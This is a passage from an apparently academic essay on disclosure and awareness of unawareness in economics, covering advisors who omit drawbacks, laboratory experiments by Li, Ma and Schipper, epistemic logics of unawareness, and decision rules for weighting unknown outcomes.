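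The argument does not apply if someone else has fixed a complete list of what the advisor must cover. If the law gives sellers a form with twelve boxes, a buyer can see that box seven is empty without knowing what belongs in it. She can treat the empty box as bad news, and a seller can remove her suspicion by filling in all twelve. Her protection then depends on whether the form's designers thought of everything that matters to her.

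### Whether candor should earn trust

The receiver could also make her deduction depend on what the advisor says. If she deducts less after he volunteers a drawback, then disclosing a drawback that lowers v by c raises her valuation whenever the deduction falls by more than c.

Suppose the option worth 70 has a minor drawback that lowers its value to 60, and the receiver deducts 25 from anything an advisor recommends without mentioning a drawback. If the advisor keeps quiet, she values the option at 45 and takes the safe option worth 50. If he mentions the drawback and she deducts only 5, she values it at 55 and accepts it. So he tells her, and both are better off.

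An advisor whose option also has the fatal drawback can still confess the minor one. The receiver then cuts the deduction for him too, takes the option and gets 0. An advisor whose option has no drawbacks has nothing to confess, so she values his option at 45 and turns it down. If she rewarded any new information, good or bad, he could earn the smaller deduction by saying, for example, that some funds charge exit fees and his does not. But almost any advisor can find something harmless to mention, so they would all earn the smaller deduction and she would again treat them alike.

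Candor is better evidence that an advisor has little to hide when advisors with more to hide would lose more by it. A broker who mentions a small exit fee may prompt his client to think about fees in general, which he would rather avoid if his other charges are outrageous. A broker who mentions the fee is therefore less likely to have outrageous charges. But the client learns little from this about risks unrelated to fees.

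Even if the advisor's motives play no part, one revelation may lower, raise or not affect her suspicion, depending on how many things she thought she might be missing. In one of Halpern and Piermont's examples, a person believes that he is either fully aware or missing exactly one thing. When he becomes aware of something new, he concludes that he now has the full picture. Under their rule, a discovery eliminates the cases in which there was nothing to discover and leaves one item fewer in the others. Applying this rule to some invented beliefs gives very different results:

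| What the receiver believed at first | Chance that something is missing, before | Chance after one revelation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing (50%) or one thing is (50%) | 50% | 0% |
| There is an even chance of a missing item, and after each discovery an even chance of another | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing is missing (50%), one thing is (10%) or five things are (40%) | 50% | 80% |

When an advisor reveals a drawback to a receiver who thought she might be missing five things, she becomes more suspicious, because she learns that she did not understand the subject as well as she might have. An advisor who expects this reaction knows that both the drawback and the extra suspicion will count against him. A receiver who expects at most one omission does reward the admission, but an advisor with several things to hide can exploit her by mentioning the least damaging one, since she will then stop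 looking for the rest.

### An experiment with a hidden feature

Li and Schipper tested a version of the example with quality and a special feature in *Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025). Their *Online Appendix for "Disclosure under Unawareness"* (2025) covers one sample from the United States and two from China. In each of 15 rounds, a seller who knows whether an object has quality 2 or 3 sends the buyer a message that may be vague but cannot exclude the true quality. The buyer then buys between one and four units, and the seller earns a fixed amount for each. Participants switch between the two roles at random, so they learn the game from both sides.

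In round 16 the object also has a feature, which is either a or b. The American version gives the buyer these payoffs in dollars, after subtracting the price:

| Units bought | Quality 2, feature a | Quality 2, feature b | Quality 3, feature b | Quality 3, feature a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

In the control treatment, both players learn about the feature before the seller sends his message. In the unawareness treatment, only the seller does. He reads on his screen that the buyer is unaware of the feature and will remain so unless he mentions it. If he doesn't, she sees a message about quality and a question about how many units she wants, as in all the earlier rounds. She has in mind the payoffs for feature b, which she has been playing with.

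Suppose the object has quality 2 and feature a. A buyer who knew this would buy one unit and get $14. An unaware buyer who hears only that the quality is 2 buys two units, expects $16 and gets $8. The seller earns $8 instead of $4. In the control treatment, the seller should not gain by hiding the feature, because a buyer who hears only about quality can assume the worst about the feature and buy one unit.

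An earlier version of *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2017) reported results for 378 participants at the University of California, Davis. An outcome counted as unraveling if the object's true combination of quality and feature was the worst one that the seller's message allowed and the buyer bought the amount that suited that combination. In the unawareness treatment, it counted only if the seller also mentioned the feature. For objects with quality 2 and feature a, where the theory predicts a difference between the treatments, 15 of 35 pairs (43 percent) reached the unraveling outcome in the control treatment, compared with 5 of 23 (22 percent) in the unawareness treatment.

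The difference is in the predicted direction but only marginally significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.08. The theory also predicts that every pair in the control treatment will unravel and that no pair in the unawareness treatment will, and neither observed rate is close to its prediction. Li and Schipper suggested that a lack of higher-order reasoning might explain the low rate in the control treatment, which fits the later finding by Benndorf and colleagues that people think few steps ahead. Buyers and sellers had one round to work through an unfamiliar four-column table.

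In 2025, Li and Schipper again reported findings consistent with the prediction, but they unexpectedly traced them to buyers' confusion after some sellers naively brought up the feature. An outcome counts as unraveling only if the buyer also buys the right amount, so her confusion can prevent unraveling even when the seller has told her what she needs to know. In the theory, unraveling fails because sellers keep quiet and buyers suspect nothing, so the experiment supports the theory's prediction better than its explanation.

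The screens in the appendix suggest one reason for the confusion. Buyers in the control treatment read about the feature before the message arrived, while buyers in the unawareness treatment who heard about it from the seller got the explanation, the new table and the message all at once. In one of the Chinese samples, their screen also lacked a reminder that the message had to include the true number. Halpern and Piermont's restaurant with the middle grade had the same problem, since its customers might misread a scale they had just discovered. A well-meaning advisor who brings up something new also has to allow for this kind of misreading.

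The experiment does not cover receivers who are aware of their unawareness. A buyer in round 16 either knew about the feature or had no reason to think anything was missing. Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, created awareness of unawareness in the laboratory, but without an advisor. Their participants chose repeatedly between sure amounts and a lottery. In some treatments they knew the lottery had outcomes they were unaware of, and in one of these they also knew how many outcomes there were.

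In Li and Schipper's Chinese samples, the unaware buyers came close to this condition just as the game ended. After a buyer made her purchase, her results screen described the feature and explained that the seller could have told her about it but chose not to. If there had been a seventeenth round with another new feature, she would have known that a seller can keep quiet about things she has never thought of. Sellers would then have had to decide whether to tell a warier buyer more.

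## How to describe a receiver who knows that something is missing

A buyer entering a seventeenth round of Li and Schipper's experiment could have thought, "There may be a feature the seller hasn't mentioned," but not, "I am unaware of feature c." A model of a suspicious receiver must therefore allow her to know that something is missing without knowing what it is. Economists' standard models of knowledge cannot do this because they rule out unawareness altogether.

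### Why ordinary models leave no room for unawareness

Economists usually model a person's knowledge using a list of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which someone sues the firm. In each state the person considers certain states possible, and she knows an event if it occurs in all of them.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, illustrate the problem with a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story. The dog barks if a human intruder enters the house, and the cat howls if a strange dog enters. One night neither animal makes a sound, and Holmes concludes that there was no intruder. Watson doesn't see what the silence means, so he still thinks there could have been a human intruder, a strange dog or no intruder. Unraveling depends on the kind of inference from silence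 that Watson misses.

On the quiet night, Watson seems to be unaware of a human intruder. He doesn't know that there was one, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he thinks a man may have come, in which case the dog would have barked and he would have known. The same holds at every further level. Suppose unawareness means lacking knowledge at every level. Watson is then unaware of a human intruder only in the state where nobody came, so in this model "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody came" are the same event. Watson doesn't know in any of the three states that nobody came, so he knows that he doesn't know it. He therefore counts as aware of that event, and so as aware of exactly which possibility he is unaware of. Dekel and colleagues find it plausible that Watson knows he is unaware of something, but unreasonable that he should be aware of what it is.

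They then ask whether any other definition of unawareness would do better, and impose three requirements:

- Plausibility: a person who is unaware of an event does not know that it has occurred, and does not know that she doesn't know. A man who hasn't foreseen that city rules will forbid his planned driveway does not go about knowing that he doesn't know about those rules.
- KU introspection: a person never knows that she is unaware of a particular event.
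- AU introspection: a person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

These sound harmless, but together they rule out unawareness in an ordinary model. Suppose the buyer of the firm is unaware of the lawsuit. By the third requirement, she is unaware of her own unawareness. Plausibility then implies that she does not know the following statement: "I do not know that I am unaware of the lawsuit." By KU introspection, this statement is true in every state. But in an ordinary model a person knows anything that is true in every state, so the buyer does know it. The contradiction means that she cannot have been unaware of the lawsuit. Write K for knowledge, U for unawareness, ¬ for "not", E for any event and Ω for the set of all states. The proof is then one line:

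U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Only the last step assumes that she knows whatever is true in every state. Dropping that assumption doesn't help much, because if she still knows everything that follows from what she knows, being unaware of one event means knowing nothing. Dekel and colleagues also try dropping both assumptions and requiring only that someone who is aware of a claim knows that it implies itself. A person who is unaware of even one thing is then unaware of everything and again knows nothing. None of these versions describes a buyer who knows a great deal about the firm but has never thought of a lawsuit.

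The problem arises because ordinary models treat a statement as just the set of states in which it is true. The statement about the lawsuit is true in every state, and so is "the shares will rise or they won't." The two are therefore the same event, and the buyer must know both or neither. These models assume that each state makes every statement either true or false, and that a person's knowledge and awareness of a statement depend only on which states it is true in. To avoid the problem, a model must drop at least one of these assumptions. Dekel and colleagues lean toward dropping the first, because the states are supposed to be both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the person's own. If the buyer has never conceived of a lawsuit, the states she imagines should leave open whether there is one.

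Some researchers dispute that ordinary models have failed. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the theorem does not show that such models rule out unawareness. They distinguish three notions of awareness and hold that ordinary state spaces can represent two of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, allows for real unawareness within the standard framework by revising the assumption that a person knows whatever is true in every state.

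### Knowing that there is something

The three requirements allow a person to know that she is unaware of something or other, but logicians needed a language that could express this knowledge.

In 1988, Fagin and Halpern had already introduced a language in which two statements could be true in all the same states and yet differ in whether a person knows them. It separated implicit knowledge, which covers everything true in all the states a person considers possible, from explicit knowledge, which also requires her to be aware of the statement. The buyer implicitly knows that someone will sue or nobody will. She doesn't know it explicitly, because she has never thought about anyone suing. But this language could express her awareness of her own unawareness only by naming what she was unaware of.

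Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning about knowledge of unawareness*, added the phrase "there is something such that", which logicians write ∃x. Let A stand for awareness and X for explicit knowledge, with 1 for the receiver and 2 for the advisor. Two formulas that look nearly alike then say very different things:

X₁ ∃x (A₂x ∧ ¬A₁x)

∃x X₁ (A₂x ∧ ¬A₁x)

In the first formula, the receiver knows that the advisor is aware of something she is unaware of. In the second, she knows this about a particular thing. This is like the difference between knowing that somebody in the office took your umbrella and knowing who did. If being aware of a sentence includes being aware of its parts, the first formula can be true, but the second never can.

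Halpern and Rêgo's 2006 conference paper *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* gives the example of an investor and a broker who both know that the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow. The broker also knows that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings, and that this has not occurred to the investor. She knows only that he is aware of something she isn't. Oddly, the broker has never formed that general thought himself, although he could give an instance of it. Halpern and Rêgo suggest an extra condition for anyone who finds this unreasonable.

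In this language, a receiver can say that the advisor knows some fact she has never thought of, and even that this fact shows that the fund is a poor investment. But she cannot say what the fact is about, so she cannot ask him a question whose answer she could check.

In the 2009 logic, she also has to be certain either that something is missing or that nothing is. Every world she considers possible contains the same sentences, and if she knows what she is aware of, her own list is the same in all of them too. Her list is therefore complete in all of these worlds or incomplete in all of them. *Reasoning about knowledge of unawareness revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2013) removed this restriction by letting the language differ between worlds. One world may contain only the sentences she is aware of and another may contain more, and she may not know which is hers. Most people who take advice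 are in this position, since they can't tell whether the advisor has covered everything.

Schipper gets similar results without formal sentences, using events in a family of state spaces, some richer than others. In his example, which meets all the requirements of Dekel and colleagues, a person is unaware of an event and unaware of that unawareness, but she knows that an expert might be aware of something she is not. The expert knows that she knows this, she knows that he knows, and so on. An advisor can therefore know about a receiver's suspicion when he decides what to tell her.

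In another of Schipper's examples, the receiver compares two experts. The first is aware of something that neither the receiver nor the second expert has thought of. The second knows whether a claim is true, while the first has thought of the claim but doesn't know whether it is true. The receiver is unaware of both matters but can still work out that a generalist and a specialist might each be worth consulting.

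### Missing objects and their properties

In these logics, the missing item is a claim. Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung let it be an object instead, such as an asset or a medical treatment. *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (Piermont, 2017) adapts their logic to study choice. In this version, a person is aware of a sentence if she is aware of every object it names. An investor who has never heard of asset B cannot think "B costs less than A," but she can think "some asset costs less than A," because that sentence names only A.

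She can therefore describe a missing object by its properties. For example, she can ask whether any fund is cheaper than those on the broker's list, much as the restaurant customer could ask for an official grade without knowing the scale.

This works only for properties the client already understands. If she has never heard of exit fees, she cannot ask for a fund without them. She could treat each fee as an object and ask, "Is there any charge you haven't mentioned?" That question covers the exit fee, but not a rule that stops her from withdrawing her money for five years. A question general enough to cover both would be too broad for her to tell whether the broker had answered it.

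As Piermont notes, Board and Chung were the first to point out that a person can be unsure whether she is fully aware only if the list of objects varies between worlds. Halpern and Rêgo let the language vary for the same reason.

### Placeholders for what is missing

The restaurant customer who suspected that unnamed ratings existed had placeholders for them in her picture of the world. Halpern and Piermont call these shadow propositions. In their simplest example, the real world contains two claims, and the receiver is aware only of the first. She considers two worlds possible. One contains the first claim and a placeholder for a claim that the advisor understands and she doesn't, and the other contains only the first claim. So she thinks the advisor may be aware of something more, but also that there may be nothing more. The actual second claim appears in neither world, so the real world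 is not among those she considers possible, though at best one of them resembles it.

A placeholder can be true or false and can be correlated with things she does understand. If the fund's costs are high in every world where she is missing something, she knows of this connection, so evidence of low costs would reassure her that nothing is missing. Halpern and Piermont also include probabilities, so she can say how likely she is to be missing something and how many such things there may be.

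When the advisor raises a new possibility, she rules out every world that has no placeholder for it. In each remaining world, she decides which placeholder the new claim might be, and the claim takes that placeholder's truth value. Suppose only one world remains, with one true placeholder and one false one, and the advisor mentions that the fund might charge an exit fee. If she thinks the exit fee is equally likely to be either placeholder, she gives it a probability of one half. She was certain which world she was in but is now unsure whether the fund charges an exit fee, so hearing of a new possibility can increase her uncertainty. If she had allowed for at most one missing item and the advisor raises two unrelated ones together, the rule puts no limits on what she may conclude.

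Placeholders therefore let the receiver prepare for an omission and make sense of what the advisor reveals, but they don't help her demand that he reveal it. She can't ask him whether "the thing I'm missing" is true, because he can't know which of his facts she means.

### A move that nobody has specified

A model of a game needs something more, because each player has to predict what the other will do. Halpern and Rêgo's *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2014) uses virtual moves for this. A player who suspects that her opponent has an option she hasn't thought of adds a branch to her game tree for "he does something else". She can't work out what would follow, so she ends the branch there with an estimate of the payoff.

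Chess programs do much the same. They cannot follow every line of play to checkmate, so they search some moves ahead and score the positions they reach, for example by counting the pieces on each side. They use these scores in place of the play they have not searched.

The receiver choosing between a safe option worth 50 and a recommended one that looks worth 70 might suspect that, once she signs, the advisor can do something she hasn't foreseen. She might estimate that this move would leave her with 10. If she also estimates that he would profit from it, she should expect him to make it, and so choose the safe option. She only needs to know roughly what the move is worth to each of them.

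An omission is a message the advisor could have sent and didn't, so the receiver can also add a virtual message: "he tells me something I haven't thought of." Unlike the unaware receivers of Heifetz and colleagues, she can then imagine that he might have said something and ask herself why he didn't. If she thinks the news would have lost him the sale, she would expect him to keep quiet. But she would also expect silence if he had nothing to tell, so she cannot infer from it that he is hiding something.

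The receiver's estimates are also much less reliable than a chess program's. Programmers can correct a program's scores by comparing them with the results of thousands of games, but a receiver who estimates the payoff of an unknown move usually has no such record. How much weight she should give that estimate when she chooses is a separate problem.

### What a suspicious person does differently

Piermont shows that awareness of unawareness can affect what people do, and so can matter to an advisor, although simple choices do not reveal it. Someone who ranks the phones she has heard of may produce the same ranking whether or not there are others. An experimenter cannot ask her about the missing phone either, because the question would make her aware of it.

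Piermont looks instead at willingness to commit. Hal will need a new phone in six months, and his mother Avril is going to buy it for him. He can leave her instructions now or pay to keep the choice open. If he is only uncertain about prices, he can tell her which phone to buy at each combination of prices, so he has no reason to pay for a delay. If he suspects that there will be a phone he has never heard of, he may have a reason to pay, because he cannot name that phone in his instructions.

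Piermont calls a plan acceptable if the person knows that waiting would not have led her to know of anything better than what the plan gives her. He proves two theorems for models with finitely many states. First, a person who is aware of every object in every state can always write an acceptable plan, however uncertain she is. Second, a person who finds every possible plan unacceptable explicitly knows that there may be something she is unaware of. Her refusal therefore can't be explained by uncertainty alone or by unawareness that she doesn't suspect.

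The converse of the second theorem does not hold, because someone who expects unfamiliar phones to appear but is sure she would not prefer them can still commit to a plan. A fully aware person may also refuse to commit for practical reasons. Piermont notes that she may prefer to wait if she doubts that a court could verify the conditions in a contract.

A receiver can defend herself by refusing to commit, even if she doesn't know what is missing. This protects her if the missing item is likely to come to light while she waits. But it can also make a better-informed party say less, as Piermont shows with an employer who offers a worker a contract.

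There are four possible tasks, x, y, z and w, and the worker has heard only of x and y. Each task's value to the employer and the worker depends on which of two states occurs, and the employer considers the states equally likely. The worker signs only if the contract gives him, in each state, at least what he thinks he could get on his own. While he knows only x and y, he estimates this at 3 in the first state and 4 in the second. If the employer mentions z, the worker realizes how little he knew, suspects there are other good options, and raises his demands to 6 and 5.

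| Contract | Worker gets (state 1, state 2) | Worker demands | Employer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x in state 1; y plus a payment of 1 in state 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3 |
| x in state 1; z in state 2 | 3, 5 | 6, 5 | 4, but the worker refuses |
| x plus a payment of 3 in state 1; z in state 2 | 6, 5 | 6, 5 | 2.5 |

The employer offers the first contract and never mentions z, even though the second would give the worker as much in one state and more in the other, and would give the employer more on average. Piermont proves that an employer hides an option that both sides would prefer in the same states only if the worker is aware of his unawareness. A worker who suspected nothing would have heard about z, because it would not have made him wonder what else there was. (He might still not hear about options on which the two disagree.)

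In this example, the worker is right to demand more. If he knew all four tasks, he could earn exactly 6 and 5 on his own, by choosing w in the first state and z in the second. But the employer foresees that the news would make him suspicious, so the worker never hears it.

An incomplete contract avoids this problem. The employer can fix task x for the first state and leave the second open. The worker accepts because x gives him the 3 he demands. If the second state occurs, the employer proposes z, which gives the worker the 5 he then demands, and the employer's average rises to 4. The employer has delayed the revelation until the worker's higher demand for the first state no longer matters. But a wary worker might ask why the employer left part of the contract blank and raise his demands before signing. Piermont considers this reaction reasonable and leaves it to future work.

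## How much weight to give the unknown when choosing

A receiver who suspects that her picture is incomplete still has to choose. Suppose she gives weight e to the possibility that the recommended option, which looks worth 70, has a drawback that makes it worth 0. She then values it at 70(1 − e), and she does at least as well to take it as the safe 50 if:

70(1 − e) ≥ 50, which means e ≤ 2/7

So she can accept if she puts the chance of such a drawback at about 29 percent or less.

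But she can't do this calculation, because she doesn't know e or that the drawback would leave her with 0 instead of, say, 30 or −500. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing without this knowledge, which differ mainly in the value they use in place of the 0.

### A value for "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add "none of the above" to the list of possible consequences. It may stand for one consequence that the decision-maker hasn't thought of, for many, or for nothing at all. She gives it a probability, which can differ between options, and a utility, which is the same for all of them. If x stands for "none of the above" and c for any consequence she has thought of, she values an option a at:

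V(a) = Σ P(a leads to c)·u(c) + P(a leads to x)·u*(x)

u*(x) is high for someone who finds the unknown exciting and low for someone who fears it. For the receiver, e is the probability that the recommended option leads to x. The threshold of 2/7 applies if u*(x) is 0 and the safe option never leads to x.

Karni and Vierø derive the utility of x, a consequence nobody can yet describe, from choices among bets that someone could settle. A person can promise to deliver x if something new turns up, but not whatever happens, because there might be nothing new to deliver. The decision-maker's choices between that conditional promise and prizes she knows show how she values x.

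In their example, a patient chooses between two medications. One has been in use for some time without side effects. The other is new and did better in tests, but it may have side effects that nobody has foreseen. Here are some invented numbers, with success worth 100 and failure worth 0:

| Medication | Success | Failure | Something else | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60 |
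| New | 68% | 12% | 20% | 68 + 0.2·u*(x) |

The patient takes the new medication if u*(x) is above −40. If she fears the unknown enough to put it at −100, the new medication is worth only 48 to her and she stays with the old one. But if she were offered a bet on which medication would succeed, she would still bet on the new one. Karni and Vierø point out that these choices together reveal awareness of unawareness. If she thought success and failure were the only possibilities, she would take the medication she considered more likely to succeed.

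The weight a decision maker gives the unknown can rise or fall after a discovery. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the framework to decisions with long time horizons.

### The worst she has thought of

Alon (2015), in *Worst-case expected utility*, does not ask the decision-maker to value the unknown separately. She behaves as if she had added one new state to her list, in which something unforeseen happens and each option gives its worst known consequence. If e is the probability of this added state, the rule is:

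V(a) = (1 − e)·(expected utility of a over the known states) + e·(lowest utility of a in any known state)

When e is 0, this is ordinary expected utility, and when e is 1, it is the worst-case rule, under which she chooses the option with the highest minimum payoff.

The rule does not help the receiver in the example. In the only column she can see, the recommended option has a payoff of 70, so that is also its worst known payoff. She values it at 70 even if she is nearly certain that something unforeseen will happen. The rule accounts only for payoffs no worse than those she can already imagine, and a selective advisor has some control over what she imagines.

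It also puts honest advisors at a disadvantage. Suppose e is 0.3 and an honest advisor mentions a 1 percent chance that the recommended option will pay nothing. The option's expected value falls only from 70 to 69.3, but its worst payoff falls from 70 to 0. She then values it at 0.7 × 69.3, or about 48.5, so she takes the safe option, which she values at 50. A less honest advisor can leave out the risk in his own option and mention a 1 percent chance that the safe one will pay nothing, which lowers her valuation of it to about 35.

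In Simon Grant and John Quiggin's 2015 model, as Karni and Vierø describe it, a favorable surprise is better than every known consequence, and an unfavorable one is worse. The decision-maker ranks options that might bring a favorable surprise first, options without surprises second, and options that might bring an unfavorable surprise last. She compares known payoffs only within each of these three groups.

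This removes the need for e, because she never estimates how likely a surprise is. But if she thinks only the recommended option could bring an unfavorable surprise, she refuses it whether it looks worth 70 or 7,000. And if an advisor convinces her that the option could bring only favorable surprises, she takes it even if it looks worth 10.

### Options she does not understand

A receiver may know the range of possible payoffs without knowing what decides between them. Walker and Dietz (2018), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, give the example of a trader who can spend $1 million on oil futures at $100 a barrel. The only influences on the price she can think of are war and peace in the Middle East. She thinks the price could end anywhere between $70 and $115 if there is peace, and between $85 and $130 if there is war. Even if she knew which would happen,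 she would not know what she would earn, so in Walker and Dietz's terms she does not understand this investment. She does understand a bet on a horse, because she is sure that it will win if it has recovered from tendinitis and lose if it hasn't.

The trader may prefer a ticket that pays $100 if Monty wins to one that pays $100 if the oil investment returns more than $1.1 million. She may also prefer a ticket that pays $100 if Monty loses to one that pays $100 if the investment returns $1.1 million or less. No probabilities fit both preferences, because if a win for Monty is more likely than the high return, a loss must be less likely than the low return. Walker and Dietz still consider the preferences reasonable, because the trader may dislike depending on something she doesn't understand.

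Their rule allows for this dislike. With h for one of their functions and a sum in place of their integral, it is:

V(a) = Σ π(s)·h( Σ μₛ(z)·φ(z) )

For each state s she can think of, she lists the payoffs z the option might bring and gives each a weight μₛ(z). She uses these weights to average φ(z), which reflects her attitude to uncertainty she can't explain, and applies h to the result. She then averages across the states using their probabilities π(s). When she knows exactly what an option pays in a state, h(φ(z)) is her ordinary utility. Walker and Dietz prove that she is averse to ignorance, beyond any aversion to ordinary risk, exactly when h is convex (curves upward).

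For example, if φ(z) is the square root of z and h squares its input, the receiver is neutral toward ordinary risk. She would value a lottery with an 80 percent chance of 70 and a 20 percent chance of 0 at its average, 56, and take it over the safe 50. If the recommended option has the same odds but she can't say what would cause the 0, she values it at 0.8² × 70, or 44.8, and refuses it. The highest e she will accept falls from 29 percent to about 15 percent.

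This extra caution is a matter of taste and gives her no further information about the option. It can also vary by subject. In a more general version of the model, the oil trader may prefer betting on oil to betting on a stock index because she considers herself an expert on oil, even though she understands neither and thinks the chances are about equal. A receiver who feels knowledgeable about a field may likewise be less cautious there, however much she is unaware of.

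### When she can choose again

A surprise can also teach the receiver something she can use later. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies a person who acts repeatedly and revises her beliefs about what causes what. In its example, a governor in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and had not thought that people might breed them to collect the money. People did, some of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before.

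In the basic model, a person like the governor is always sure that the truth is among the explanations he is considering, however often events have proved him wrong. In an extended version, the person suspects that it may not be. She can't predict what she would learn, so she gives a value v* to any discovery that would make her abandon her present view. She also estimates the chance ξ(a) that an action a will lead to one. The rule is:

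V*(a) = ξ(a)·v* + (1 − ξ(a))·[expected payoff now + δ·(expected value of choosing again with what she has learned)]

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later payoffs count for less.

In Halpern and colleagues' version of the story, the governor expects −1 from the bounty and −2 from doing nothing, but the bounty brings −5. Suppose he had chosen only once and had guessed that a surprise would be worth −5. The bounty would then have been worth trying only if he put the chance of a surprise at 25 percent or less.

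Being able to choose again can make a receiver much bolder. Suppose she faces the choice between 50 and 70 every year, with a discount factor of 0.9. The safe option is worth 500 to her if she always takes it, and the recommended one is worth 700 if it has no drawback. Suppose also that any drawback would appear in the first year, leave her with 0 for that year, and let her switch to the safe option afterward. She would then get 450 in all, so trying the recommended option is worthwhile if:

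450ξ + 700(1 − ξ) ≥ 500, which means ξ ≤ 80 percent

With a single choice, the limit was 29 percent. But she gets this benefit only if the drawback appears quickly and she can leave. A fund that locks up her money for ten years meets neither condition.

Halpern and colleagues add that the chance of discovering something new makes an action attractive only when the familiar alternatives have poor outcomes. A patient whose usual medication has stopped working has more reason to try an unfamiliar one than a patient who is doing well.

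### Which option the suspicion falls on

Suspicion changes the receiver's choice only if it counts more heavily against one option than the other. A general belief that people always leave something out therefore doesn't help her choose. If she deducts 25 from both options, she compares 45 with 25 instead of 70 with 50, and still takes the recommended one. If both options instead have the same chance e of leading to an unknown outcome of the same value, the gap between them shrinks from 20 to 20(1 − e), but the recommended option stays ahead unless e is 1.

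The 2/7 threshold assumes that the safe option is completely free of unknown drawbacks. If it might also turn out to be worth 0, she can accept more risk from the recommended one:

| Chance of an unknown drawback in the safe option | Highest acceptable chance in the recommended option |
|---|---|
| 0% | 29% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 50% |

She therefore needs to estimate roughly how much each option exposes her to the unknown. A long record can help, as it did with the old medication, but only if faults would have come to light by now. Ten years is long enough for her to discover the charges on a savings account, but not those on a pension that won't start paying for another thirty years. She may also be able to tell which option to suspect from the advisor's interests, though she then has to judge his motives.

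### When the unknown has no lower limit

The threshold also depends on how bad she thinks the unknown could be. Suppose again that the safe option carries no unknown risk, and let u* be the value she gives to an unknown consequence of the recommended one. She accepts if e is at most 20/(70 − u*):

| Value given to the unknown consequence, u* | Highest acceptable e |
|---|---|
| 30 | 50% |
| 0 | 29% |
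| −100 | 12% |
| −1,000 | 1.9% |
| −10,000 | 0.2% |

For any e above zero, some value of u* is bad enough to make her refuse. If she sets no lower limit on u* and prepares for the worst, she will refuse every option that might contain something unknown, however good it looks. An honest advisor can't reassure her, because he can't prove that he has mentioned everything. If she admits that the safe option could also go wrong without limit, the worst-case rule gives her no reason to prefer either option.

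Karni and Vierø avoid this problem by giving the unknown a single finite utility. Walker and Dietz assume that all payoffs lie within a known range, which they consider natural for investments. The receiver can sometimes make the same assumption. If she buys shares with her own money, she can lose no more than she paid. But if she guarantees a friend's business debts without a cap, her losses have no such limit, so her ignorance of what could go wrong matters far more.

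### Where the weight could come from

The receiver here doesn't know what the possible drawbacks are, so they can't set e by estimating the chance of each one and adding up the results. They need another way to choose e.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they ask how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species nobody has seen. Karni and Vierø mention a rule that goes back to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. After N observations of t different kinds, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is:

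1/(N + t + 1)

Suppose the receiver looks back at 20 purchases and sorts them into four kinds of outcome. The rule gives a chance of 1/25, or 4 percent, that the next purchase will have a fifth kind of outcome. If all 20 outcomes had been different from one another, the chance of a new kind would be 1/41, or 2.4 percent. If all 20 had been the same, it would be 1/22, or 4.5 percent. The rule therefore gives a lower chance of surprise to a buyer who has been surprised every time than to one who has seen the same outcome every time. This makes the rule hard to recommend to someone worried about what she may be missing.

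In Karni and Vierø's own model, the probability is the decision-maker's personal belief, and her bets reveal it. Someone could offer her a bet that pays a prize if a consequence outside her list occurs. If she finds this bet exactly as attractive as a known 15 percent chance of the same prize, she puts the probability of an unlisted consequence at 15 percent. This measures her belief but gives her no reason to think it is a good one.

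She can do better by counting her own surprises. If she has followed 20 recommendations and in three cases later discovered a drawback she had never thought of that would have changed her mind, she can estimate e at about 15 percent, which is low enough to accept the option worth 70. This works even though she couldn't have named the drawbacks beforehand. But her count leaves out drawbacks she never discovered, so the estimate may be too low, and it may not apply well to a new advisor or an unfamiliar kind of purchase.

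The count also leaves out every recommendation she refused. Halpern and colleagues describe an imaginary tribe whose members pray before dawn every day because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They never skip a day, so they never find out whether it would rise anyway. Similarly, a receiver who turns down every recommendation never finds out how many of the options were sound, so she can't correct her estimate unless she can learn from people who accepted.

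If she has only a rough idea of e, she could also use a range. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, review models that replace a single probability with a range, such as 45 to 55 percent for heads on an untested coin. If she puts e between 10 and 40 percent, the recommended option is worth between 42 and 63, and whether she accepts depends on which end of the range she uses. A rough idea is enough when the advantage is large. If the recommended option looked worth 200 and its drawback would still leave her with 0, she could accept with e as high as 75 percent.

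### After a surprise in the laboratory

Someone who has just discovered that others kept something from her may become more cautious about everything. Ma and Schipper tested this with 437 participants at the University of California, Davis. Everyone first made 16 choices between a lottery and sure amounts ranging from $9.00 to $16.50. They then made 16 choices with a second lottery, and finally repeated the original 16. The first lottery had nothing hidden, and the five treatments differed only in what participants saw of the second:

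| What participants saw of the second lottery | Participants |
|---|---|
| All five payments and how likely each was | 108 |
| Three payments, with no hint of others | 82 |
| Three payments and a question mark for each hidden one | 81 |
| Three payments and a sign that others existed, but not how many | 86 |
| All five payments, but not how likely the lowest two were | 80 |

Ma and Schipper gave only relative chances, such as one payment being twice as likely as another, because the ordinary probabilities of the visible payments would have added up to less than 100 percent and revealed that others were hidden. In the treatments with hidden payments, participants could see $14, $20 and $25 but not $0 and $8. The visible payments alone averaged $17.32, more than any sure amount on offer. The lottery's true average was $13, and there was about a one-in-three chance of a hidden payment coming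 up. When one did, participants saw a message on the screen announcing a surprise, and that payment was visible from then on.

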